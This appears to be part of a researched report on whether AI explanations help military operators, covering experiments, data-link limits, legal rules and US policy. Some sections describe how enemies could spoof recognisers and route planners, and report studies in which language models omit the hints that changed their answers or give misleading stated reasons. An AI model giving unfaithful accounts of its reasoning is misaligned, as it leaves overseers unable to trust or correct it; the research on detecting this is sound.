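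In the programme's retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) concluded that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They also concluded that explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong.

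That last conclusion fits the first convoy experiment but not Chan's. The programme covered many systems and tasks, so its general conclusions do not predict how a particular display will work for a particular crew.

### Why explanations catch errors in some tasks and not others

Explanations seem to help most when they give a reason that the operator can check and that is wrong whenever the advice is wrong. In the first convoy experiment, the explanation "because of a possible roadside bomb" stopped being valid as soon as headquarters reported that the danger had passed. Operators could easily compare the explanation with the report because both were about the same danger.

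In Chan's experiment, the reasons for a wrong recommendation could all be true. Suppose the drone's camera shows an ordinary fishing boat that is moving normally and giving off no suspicious signals. The agent labels it neutral and lists those three facts. If the boat's identification signal contradicts its appearance, the operator has to find that elsewhere on the screen. The list may make the operator less likely to look, because the three facts are good evidence for "neutral". The Patriot crew could have faced the same problem in 2003.

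This account is an inference from the experiments' designs, and other differences between the experiments could explain the results. Chan's participants had less room to improve, because they already corrected 83% of the wrong recommendations with the simplest display, while convoy participants without reasons rejected fewer than half of the bad detours. The colour codes that Chan's participants had also seen may have provided much of the benefit of an explanation before the written reasons appeared.

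An explanation could be more useful if it listed the information the agent had not used. In Chan's task, the display could have shown that the recommendation did not use the ship's own radar or the vessel's identification signal. This would have directed the operator to the information most likely to overturn the recommendation. But the message would be the same for every vessel, so operators might soon stop reading it. A display that automatically compared the sources and flagged disagreements would avoid that problem.

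The type of automation may also matter. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on industrial plant automation. In two of them, making the behaviour of individual automated components visible appeared to improve people's performance. The third did not find this benefit for an agent that took over whole procedures. This is a reason for caution about expecting the benefit with route-planning agents, whose decisions combine many steps. However, a planner that waits for approval leaves the person more control than an agent that acts alone.

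### When an explanation mainly raises trust

In the first convoy experiment, trust was lowest in the group that made the best decisions. People who saw only the reason rated their trust in RoboLeader at 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. Those who also saw the age of the report rated their trust at 61.6 and accepted more than twice as many bad detours. The reason may have reduced trust by making RoboLeader's mistakes easier to see, as a useful explanation of an unreliable agent should.

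In other experiments, trust rose without a matching improvement in understanding or performance. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored the simulated infantry robot mentioned earlier. One group saw the robot's current status, another also saw its reasoning, and a third also saw its reasoning and predictions. Only the group that saw status and reasoning trusted the robot more after the experiment than before. No group was significantly better at answering questions about the situation.

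*Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) found a similar split among 180 online participants. Explanations that helped people perceive the situation improved their performance, while those that helped them understand its meaning increased their trust. People also benefited more from explanations that informed their own decision than from those that steered them towards a particular choice. This suggests that a display should show the facts, such as the dangers on each route, before the reasons for its recommendation.

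Designers sometimes want operators to trust a system more. Kox, van den Boogaard and Turjaka (2024) found that when a robot deviated from its expected behaviour, people's trust fell if the robot was less transparent but stayed the same if it was more transparent. Maintaining trust prevents an operator from overriding a robot that leaves a planned road because it has detected a mine, but it could also stop the operator from stepping in when the robot has mistaken a rock for a mine. The outcome affected trust equally in both conditions, so transparency did not make people ignore the results. In a military mission, however, the operator may learn the outcome too late to step in.

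Ratings of an explanation are an even less direct measure of whether it improves decisions. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), participants rated whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and useful, and whether it showed how accurate the system was. The scenarios included a search-and-rescue drone. These ratings can help a designer choose clearer wording, but they do not show whether people's trust is justified. In Dzindolet and colleagues' study, students trusted even unreliable aids more after an explanation.

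### What happens under time pressure?

Most of these experiments put little time pressure on the final decision. Wright and colleagues gave participants 15 seconds to acknowledge each recommendation, then paused the simulation until they accepted or rejected the advice, so the convoy did not move towards the danger while they read. Chan asked participants to be quick as well as accurate, but set no deadline that would force them to answer before they were ready.

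In Chan's experiment, people who correctly overruled the agent took about seven seconds longer when they saw its reasons. A ship's crew tracking a distant vessel can probably spare that time, but a Patriot crew with about a minute to decide would find it harder, especially with several objects to judge. Chan's participants took at least 24 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, whichever display they saw. That is longer than the reported reviews of Lavender's output, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

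A heavy workload can also make extra information more valuable. Chan describes a 2014 study by Rovira and colleagues in which people reassigned surveillance aircraft with the help of an imperfect aid. Information about the context behind the aid's decisions improved performance when the task was demanding, but not when it was easy. People with an easy task may have had time to work out the context themselves.

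By contrast, Chan also cites Duggan and colleagues, who argued that operators in a time-sensitive military situation struggled to process everything on the display. These findings are compatible if the effect on workload depends on which information is shown. One sentence that identifies the disputed fact may save more time than it takes to read, but a list of every factor and its weight probably won't.

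Researchers could test how much time crews need to benefit from reasons on a real system by giving them the same recommendations, with and without reasons, at deadlines of 10, 20 and 60 seconds. If the reasons helped only at 60 seconds, a commander would know when to use the display without reasons and when the crew was deciding too quickly to check the advice.

### Do the results apply to trained crews?

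The convoy participants had about an hour and a half of training and little reason to care what happened to the vehicles. The researchers excluded three volunteers from the first experiment and two from the second for falling asleep during their sessions. Chan's participants were older, with an average age of 37, and worked in defence research, but they were not a ship's crew. They received about 45 minutes of training, and 78% could program a computer, so they may have been unusually comfortable with an agent's reasoning.

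Explanations could be more useful to experts, who are better able to recognise a poor reason. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which air traffic controllers watched two agents manage a simulated sector. The display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decisions. Controllers noticed that one agent was taking into account the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots, which the controllers considered trivial. They could therefore judge that the agent was too cautious, whereas a student might have accepted its reason because it sounded sensible.

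These sessions were for improving the design, not a controlled test of whether the controllers made better decisions. They show that experts can use an explanation to find a fault, but not how often they would do so while handling traffic themselves.

Expertise could also make explanations less necessary. An experienced crew may already know the dangers on both routes, as the participants in the second convoy experiment did. Their decisions hardly changed when they saw the agent's reasons. Explanations would then most help new crews, or experienced ones in unfamiliar terrain.

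In the first convoy experiment, people who were better at mentally rotating objects made more correct route decisions than others when they saw the reason alone, but the two groups scored about the same when they saw no reason. An army that selects operators for spatial ability might therefore gain more from explanations than the average result suggests, although this comparison included only 20 people.

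Error rates are a bigger obstacle to applying the results. The agents in these experiments were wrong about 30% to 38% of the time, partly so that researchers could observe enough mistakes. Crews may expect far fewer errors from a fielded system. With an agent that is right 98% of the time, about 70% of participants would see no mistakes in 18 recommendations (0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.70). Chan chose a lower reliability partly because a very reliable agent may encourage over-reliance. Explanations that helped students reject frequent errors may be much less helpful to a crew that hasn't seen an error in weeks.

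The explanations in the convoy and ship experiments were also clearer than many real ones would be. RoboLeader gave short, readable reasons that the researchers had designed for the task, while the saliency maps described earlier can be harder to read and less faithful. The experiments therefore tested how people use clear reasons, and their results probably overstate the benefit of adding a saliency map to an existing recogniser.

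A stronger test would use trained crews, explanations from the actual software and errors rare enough to surprise the crews. Researchers would need long trials or many crews to collect enough errors. They could make this easier by planting errors in routine simulator training over several months, as long as a comparison group saw the same recommendations without explanations.

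## What makes explanations hard to supply in the field?

Wright and colleagues paused their convoy simulation while participants read the agent's reasons, but in a war, new targets arrive while analysts are still reading about the last one. A unit may also have poor data links, allies without clearance to see the evidence, and an enemy trying to fool the software.

### Too many targets for the staff

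On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit over 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes per target to look at the image, read the software's reasons and check them against one other source. That is about 83 hours of work, or one 12-hour shift for seven people. A targeting cell of 20, like the one Probasco studied, could manage this if about a third of its members did nothing else.

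But analysts also have to review the flags that turn out to be false. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, only 16% of the flags were right. At that rate, analysts would have to review about 6,200 flags to find 1,000 targets. Probasco also reports that army leaders hope to use MSS to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss.

| Workload | Review time at five minutes each | Analysts needed |
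|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 83 hours a day | 7, working 12-hour shifts |
| 6,200 flags a day | 517 hours a day | 43, working 12-hour shifts |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 83 hours every hour | 83 at any moment |

At 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds for each, even if all 20 did nothing but review targets. Reviewers spend most of the five minutes checking the reasons, not reading them. In Chan's ship experiment, reasons added about seven seconds to each correct rejection of the agent's advice, which would come to less than two hours of work over 1,000 decisions.

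Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a queue forms when software scans a wide area and flags thousands of objects within seconds. If 1,000 flags arrive together and ten analysts each take five minutes per flag, the last one waits more than eight hours, by which time a vehicle may have driven away.

Their remedy is to vary the amount of human review. A controller uses fuzzy logic, like the drone-swarm planner described earlier, to combine the recogniser's confidence with the risk tolerance the commander sets on a dial. A confidence of 66 out of 100 might count as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 as half "low" and half "moderate". Four rules then apply with equal weight. If one calls for maximum review (1), two for moderate review (0.5 each) and one for minimum review (0), the average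 is 0.5, which means moderate review. If the average is below 0.25, the software carries out every step except the final approval, which a person always gives.

This would shorten the queue, but it relies on the confidence score, which can be high for an object unlike anything in the training data. Such an object would skip the earlier checks, leaving only the officer giving final approval to catch the mistake. Lowrance and colleagues proposed the controller without testing it. One safeguard would be to send a random 5% of the high-confidence flags for full review, which would show how often such flags were wrong. For 1,000 flags, this would take an analyst about four hours.

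Lack of time is a weaker excuse for omitting explanations when strikes are planned. Lowrance and colleagues note that staff usually prepare these strikes 24 to 96 hours ahead, which leaves time to read an explanation and follow it up.

### Thin data links

A slow connection can easily carry a label but may not be able to carry an image. The table assumes a 9,600-bit-per-second link and illustrative message sizes.

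| Message | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Label, position and time | 200 bytes | 0.2 seconds |
| Three class scores and a one-sentence reason | 150 bytes | 0.1 seconds |
| Saliency map as a grid of 14 by 14 cells | 196 bytes | 0.2 seconds |
| Small greyscale picture of the object, 64 by 64 pixels | 4,096 bytes | 3.4 seconds |
| Full image | 1 megabyte | 14 minutes |

A low-bandwidth link can justify holding back full images, but not the scores, which take up little data. The saliency map is also small, though it means little without a picture to lay it over. A sensible design would send the label, scores and a small picture automatically, and keep the full image at the sensor for anyone who asks for it. If the enemy then jams the link, the recipient still has the small picture.

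Another option is to run the software at the user's location. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) looks at language models that work without a connection. Such a model can explain a recommendation during a communications blackout, but only from the evidence it already has.

Portable computers also limit model size. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Among open-source models, it focused on small ones of around ten billion parameters because these suit field use. The best models averaged about 95%, while Mistral 7B, one of the smallest, averaged 81%. A unit with a poor connection may therefore have to rely on a model that answers questions about these rules less accurately.

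### Evidence that some users may not see

An explanation can reveal how an army collects intelligence. "We intercepted the crew's radio" is a useful reason for calling a vehicle hostile, but an enemy who learned of the interception would change radios. The army may therefore remove that reason before it shares the report with an ally.

Withholding evidence from an ally can make the rest of the explanation misleading. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be hostile or not. An image makes "hostile" three times as likely as "not hostile", and an intercepted message multiplies those odds by ten, giving odds of 30 to 1, or about 97%. If the message is withheld, the ally receives the 97% estimate with only the image, which alone supports 75%. The ally may then distrust a sound estimate, or wrongly conclude that images of this kind justify near certainty.

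The report could instead give two figures, 75% based on the image alone and 97% with the withheld evidence included. It could also give the withheld source a code number, so that the ally would not count it twice if it appeared in a second report. Even this reveals that secret evidence exists, which may sometimes be too much to disclose.

Deciding what an ally may see also takes time, and CSIS calls the American process for releasing intelligence to other countries notoriously slow. MSS includes a tool that tracks the release rules, handles requests and sends approved material to partners. A language model helps staff search the rules. The tool can speed up a decision, but it doesn't make secret sources safe to share.

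Vendors also keep details of their software secret. Probasco counts at least 21 companies that helped to develop MSS, so a single answer may depend on software from several of them. Users can still probe a closed recogniser by hiding parts of the image or training a copy of the recogniser, though both methods have the limits described earlier. An army has the most leverage before it buys, when it can make access to the model's internal values a condition of the contract.

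### Enemies who learn which features matter

The readable recogniser described earlier scored a vehicle 3.8 for "tank", using weights of 2 for tracks, 3 for a turret and −4 for a cargo bed. An enemy who learned those weights would know what to disguise. A cover over the turret and a false cargo bed might change the software's estimates to 0.1 for "turret" and 0.8 for "cargo bed". The score would then fall to 1.8 + 0.3 − 3.2 = −1.1, and the tank would pass as something else. The enemy could also put a false turret on a tracked tractor to attract a missile.

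Route planners have the same weakness. In the earlier grid example, with no radar, the direct route totaled 10 points and the detour 16. A cheap transmitter imitating a radar over one cell of the direct route would raise that cell from 1 point to 20, and the route's total to 29. The planner would then choose the detour because its total is lower, and the enemy could be waiting there.

Keeping a system's reasons secret only partly protects it from deception. An enemy can guess that a turret matters, and can put out several decoys to see which ones draw fire. Hiding the reasons from operators also makes it harder for them to notice deception. An operator who knows that the system based its label on a turret can look for signs that the turret is fake, and a commander who knows that a single radar report changed the route can ask for a second source.

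Lowrance and colleagues list concealment and spoofing among the threats to AI targeting, but they do not measure how much an explanation would help an enemy. Until someone does, a reasonable compromise is to show operators the reasons for individual answers and restrict access to the full list of weights and thresholds. Combining different sensors also helps, because a plywood turret that looks real on camera may look wrong on radar.

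### Updates that outdate what people have learned

MSS developers worked with the 18th Airborne Corps in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback. Probasco describes how soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Frequent updates help fix such problems, but they can also invalidate what operators have learned about the software.

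Suppose the old version of a target-recognition program labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The new version corrects 80 of the 100 errors but mislabels 50 images that the old one got right, for a total of 930 correct. Operators have learned to trust the program on the kinds of image that it now mislabels. If the army uses a copy of the old version to explain the new one's answers, the explanations may be wrong too.

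Developers can reduce this problem by running the old and new versions on the same images before each release and showing operators examples of answers that changed, especially those that went from right to wrong. Each explanation should also carry the version number of the software that produced it, and developers should retrain any copy used to explain the original whenever the original changes.

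Politics can force a larger change. Anthropic's Claude had powered the language features of MSS, but in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, according to CSIS. Vendors then had to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. Users of a replacement would have to learn how it behaves from scratch. If judgments the old model marked "likely" were right 80% of the time and the replacement's are right 60% of the time, an analyst who still reads the word the old way will be overconfident.

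### Does a readable system have to be less accurate?

Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, describes a trade-off in which the AI systems that perform best are the hardest to explain. She argues that models simple enough to follow are too limited for many real tasks, but she gives no measurements. We Count's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a report by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, similarly says that the processes deep learning models are often too complex for a readable alternative.

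In the results described earlier, concept bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, but the later audit on bird photographs suggests that some of that accuracy came from information their named concepts did not express. If so, those concepts explained less of the models' predictions than they appeared to.

The accuracy of opaque models can also be misleading. Li and colleagues' most accurate radar recogniser relied heavily on the background and beat one that relied mainly on the vehicle by only one percentage point. Giving up that point of accuracy might be worthwhile in a landscape where the background doesn't help identify the vehicle.

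Suppose an opaque recogniser is right 98% of the time in familiar terrain and 80% in unfamiliar terrain, while a readable one is right 95% and 90% of the time. If p is the share of images from unfamiliar terrain, the two are equally accurate when

98 − 18p = 95 − 5p

which gives p = 3/13, or about 23%. Above that share, the readable recogniser is more accurate. These numbers are invented, and a readable model could also do worse in both settings, so an army would have to test both on terrain missing from the training data. Mohan makes a related point, that people should not assume a higher-performing system makes more accurate or less biased decisions, because its flaws are harder to detect.

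The trade-off does not apply to every kind of explanation. Grad-CAM produces its map from a trained network without changing the answer, so it does not reduce accuracy, though the map may not accurately reflect how the network reached that answer. A grid-based route planner can display the values it used to compare routes without changing the route. The difficulty arises when a person must be able to understand every step of a neural recogniser.

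### Do language models give their real reasons?

According to C4ISRNET, Thomas Kenney, the chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that an algorithm should explain its decisions to its user instead of leaving people to ask the engineer. Language models appear to offer this, since they will write a clear paragraph in seconds if an officer asks why. CSIS describes how they can help MSS users interpret an enemy's intentions, find patterns in thousands of detections and develop courses of action.

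A language model's explanation is least reliable when the model is explaining another program's answer. If a separate recogniser has labelled a vehicle "tank", a language model given only the image and the label cannot determine what the recogniser relied on. It can point out a turret, which may be useful evidence for the label, but the recogniser may have relied on something else.

Researchers have tested whether language models can explain their own answers. A common method is to ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and, if the answer changes, check whether the model's explanation cites the hint as an influence. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

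*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these, ranging from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, far above the earlier 39%, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The rates therefore depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

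How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged only 36% of hints that cited the model's own supposed earlier answer, and 54% of those that cited an expert's opinion. A prompt written in a headquarters might similarly include last week's assessment that a building was hostile, or a colonel's remark that it probably is. Either could change the model's answer without appearing in the reasons it gives.

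Users may also see less than the researchers did. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 88% of their working but only 29% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that models suppress the admission, but short answers may simply leave out most of the working. In either case, an officer who reads only the final answer will often miss what changed it.

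Ordinary details can have the same effect as planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on yes-or-no decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail at a time and checked whether the model cited it. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when applications mentioned that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The model cited religion in only 12% of the cases where its decision changed. Given two applications with identical finances, it described the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other.

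An effect of 3.7 percentage points in these civilian tasks is small for one applicant, but it means about 37 more approvals per 1,000 decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models in a simulated military crisis, warns that hidden biases could have far more severe consequences in military use.

There is also evidence that the reasons carry real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. The observers were five other language models. If A is their accuracy with the explanation and B their accuracy without it, the score is

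(A − B) / (1 − B)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% gains 9 of the 30 possible points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models in the study scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that its explanations contain some information about how it decides.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than steer it into four women. Its stated reason was a preference for not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer into the men. An officer who relied on the stated reason would have predicted that the car would drive on.

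Small models gave misleading explanations most often, at rates of about 13% to 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for larger ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also found that size helped. It asked models what change to the input would reverse their answer, then tested whether that change worked. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Young found almost no relationship with size, and Mayne and colleagues found none among commercial models, so larger models do not always give more truthful explanations. But the small models best suited to portable computers probably need the most checking.

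*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) disputes whether such tests can measure faithfulness at all, because a language model may give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. Asking for an explanation can also make the answer less accurate. This is a fair objection to treating any of the percentages as exact, and another reason for an officer not to assume that an explanation requested later describes how the model reached its original answer.

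### What should a staff officer do with a written justification?

A persuasive justification may do little to help its reader catch mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to science and mathematics problems that they could not easily solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation and judged whether each answer was correct.

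| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Justification of the answer | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full working | 75% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided justification made participants more willing to accept right answers, and they rated it the most helpful, but it did not help them reject wrong ones. Arguments for and against gave the best result for wrong answers, but the drop from 54% to 47% could be chance because each figure rests on only about 100 judgements. The participants were also high-school graduates, not officers. Still, asking for the case against a recommendation takes little effort and may bring up something the officer can check.

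The officer should treat each sentence of a justification as a claim and look for its source. The officer can check "the vehicle has a turret" against the image, and "the building has been in military use since 2013" against a dated record. To check a statement such as "the pattern suggests hostile intent", the officer must first break it down into observations. If the facts are correct, they support the recommendation even if the model reached it for other reasons.

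The officer can find out what influenced the model by changing the input and running it again. Suppose the prompt includes the colonel's remark that a building is probably hostile, and the model agrees in eight runs out of ten. If it agrees in only three out of ten without the remark, the colonel's opinion is probably the main influence on the answer, regardless of the stated justification. The officer needs several runs because the answers vary, and a busy staff could do this only for its most important decisions.

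For routine decisions, a safer design would limit the language model to putting recorded reasons into words. A route planner could supply the times, risks and rejected alternatives, and the language model could turn them into a paragraph. Ordinary software could then check that every number in the paragraph matched the planner's record.

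## Must the reasons be explainable, or can testing and training take their place?

Officers who cannot get trustworthy reasons from their software can keep it out of decisions about force, or they can look for other grounds for relying on it, such as testing, training and limits on its use. Whether those grounds are enough is partly a legal question.

### What does the law require?

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, apply directly to a target label. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take all feasible measures to avoid or reduce civilian harm, including verifying that the target is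 military.

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues that commanders need explanations to follow all three. His strongest example is target verification, which he says is difficult without knowing what information led the software to recommend the target and how the software weighed that information.

Sullivan makes a similar argument about distinction. An American naval handbook tells combatants to make "an honest determination" from "all relevant available facts", and a commander cannot consider facts that only the software has processed. He accepts that AI may be better than people at recognising ordinary military targets. He is more doubtful about civilians who lose their protection by participating directly in the fighting, because the handbook says international law does not define direct participation.

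The table separates the legal obligations, as Sullivan describes them, from what he infers about AI.

| Rule | Obligation | Inference about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Use reasonable judgement to tell military targets from civilians | Commanders need to know the basis for the output |
| Proportionality | Weigh expected civilian harm against concrete and direct military advantage | Commanders need to know how the software weighed the two |
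| Precautions | Verify targets and take "constant care" to spare civilians | Commanders need to know what led to the recommendation |

"Constant care" comes from Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that the United States has not ratified. The treaty wording that Sullivan quotes does not mention explanations. His inference assumes that commanders verify a target by examining the software's reasoning, but they can often use other evidence. If the software labels a vehicle "tank" and a second drone films its gun and turret from the other side, the commander has verified the target without needing to know why the software chose that label. The inference is much stronger if the commander has no other evidence, as with a Lavender score for a man whom no officer has investigated.

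*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) cites a provision that better supports showing more than a yes or no. Article 50(1) of the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". If a well-calibrated system gives a 62% chance that a man is a fighter but displays only "fighter", the officer cannot see the 38% chance that the man is a civilian, and so has no reason to apply the rule. The provision does not state how much doubt is enough, but a score would show the officer that there is doubt. A score is also much easier to supply than a faithful account of how a neural network works.

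A recogniser that only labels vehicles does not weigh civilian harm, so Sullivan's point about proportionality applies to systems that also estimate harm or rank targets. Militaries are bringing AI into such decisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Sullivan quotes Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" are possible in assessing military advantage. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise calls proportionality a subjective assessment that requires human judgement. If that is right, no explanation would make software fit to judge proportionality, but an explanation could still help the person who does, for example by showing where the software had counted civilians.

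Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, noted that commanders already use systematic methods to estimate civilian harm, and suggested that a weapon could be allowed to fire only if its own explanation met certain criteria. This safeguard would fail whenever the explanation misrepresented how the system reached its decision, because the criteria would test only the explanation. She also made a safer suggestion, that operators could study a system's explanations in simulations, learn which cues it relies on, and then decide what to delegate to it. Investigators could trace later failures to whoever made that decision.

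The law also supports testing. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and they can hardly do this for a trained system without testing it. But the review covers a type of weapon, while the rules on distinction and precautions apply to each attack, so a commander cannot justify a particular strike merely by showing that the weapon passed its review.

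### What have governments committed to?

The Pentagon's principle of traceability concerns people's understanding of a system rather than the system's own explanations. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, relevant personnel must "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", how developers built it, and how to operate it. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, notes that the directive does not cover how people should gain this understanding. A good course on a target-recognition system's training data and known errors might be enough, even if the system never explained its answers.

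The directive also requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department sets this rule for itself. In a June 2026 letter to the congressional armed services committees, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) warned that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control.

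NATO's first AI strategy was more explicit. According to Sullivan, it listed "Explainability and Traceability" as a principle and required military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The revised strategy reaffirmed the alliance's principles but set no goals for explainability. The American-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy does not mention explainability. It calls for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent and auditable". An inspector could read all of that documentation without learning why a recogniser classified a particular vehicle as a tank.

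In January 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that mentions neither explainability nor traceability (Department of War, 2026). The word "interpretable" appears once, to describe the results of a deterrence project. The secretary tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding in areas that include testing, evaluation and certification, and he sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

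An army that relies on testing instead of explanation needs more testing, so the strategy also weakens the main alternative to explanation. The secretary instead proposes continuous experimentation in the field, with feedback from operators within days. This should expose the faults operators notice, but it will do less to expose wrong target labels, because an analyst may never learn what a flagged vehicle really was.

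Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy counts "responsible AI" among the blockers. The memo is less direct. It redefines the term in a separate section, which rejects ideological "tuning" and requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". It also orders the department's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy. Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office has since become the Super Intelligence Office. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced that the office leads a project under the same strategy to build AI agents for targeting. The strategy describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

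### Is a person's approval enough?

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups and research institutes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the testimony of three of them.

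Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amnesty International's Amanda Klasing warned that this speed makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

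An explanation does not give officers time to check it or permission to reject the system's advice. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in Iran, Central Command generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if every target had come with a faithful explanation, officers would still have needed time to check it and a commander willing to wait.

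Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued that policymakers should worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex one reached its recommendation. He also called for specialised training for people who work with targeting systems. Most of his proposals do not require the system to explain its advice to the operator.

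### Why put predictability first?

Wood, a philosopher, has made the fullest case against making explanations central. His 2024 paper starts with weapons that contain little or no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar transmitters. A soldier who fires one needs to know when it will go wrong, and training can teach that without covering how to design or repair the missile. Wood thinks the same is largely true of opaque AI, and that the important thing is for people to be able to predict how the system will behave where they plan to use it.

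He agrees that explanations help engineers, who can correct a system's strange mistake faster when they can see what caused it. Explanations help less during a mission. Nobody is there to read an unsupervised weapon's explanations, and an operator who does supervise a system may have only seconds to read them. A short explanation may omit the factor that caused the error, while one detailed enough to include it may be understandable only to a computer scientist.

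Wood also fears that explanations will make armies careless about training. Commanders may assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, or that they can move from one system to another after a general course. He warns that explainability could become a "check box" that lets an army field a system that nobody knows well enough to handle.

His main historical example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system was probably opaque to its crew in practice, but Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and poor cooperation between units. He argues that better communication would have prevented it. The example shows that a readable system can still be part of a disaster, but not that reasons are useless to a crew. In the first convoy experiment,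 giving people a short reason cut the number of bad detours they accepted by about 65%.

Wood's argument also openly assumes that armies are trying to follow the law and that they set their systems to avoid false positives, even if this means missing real targets. The officers who described Lavender said the army approved it for wide use despite knowing that about 10% of its labels were wrong. If commanders choose a loose threshold, crews may predict the software's behaviour very well and still strike many of the wrong people.

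### People as handlers

In his 2026 paper, Wood develops the alternative by comparing opaque systems to military dogs. A dog's handler cannot read its mind, but can learn when it is reliable, when it is likely to misbehave and when to keep it on the leash. Wood wants armies to treat people who work with opaque AI as handlers and make them responsible for what the system does.

Handlers would join the project while developers were still training the system. They would see the data and the system's mistakes, and try to trick or break the software. In the field they could refuse to use it, even if an officer had ordered the mission. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. This is much more demanding than a short course for buyers of a finished product.

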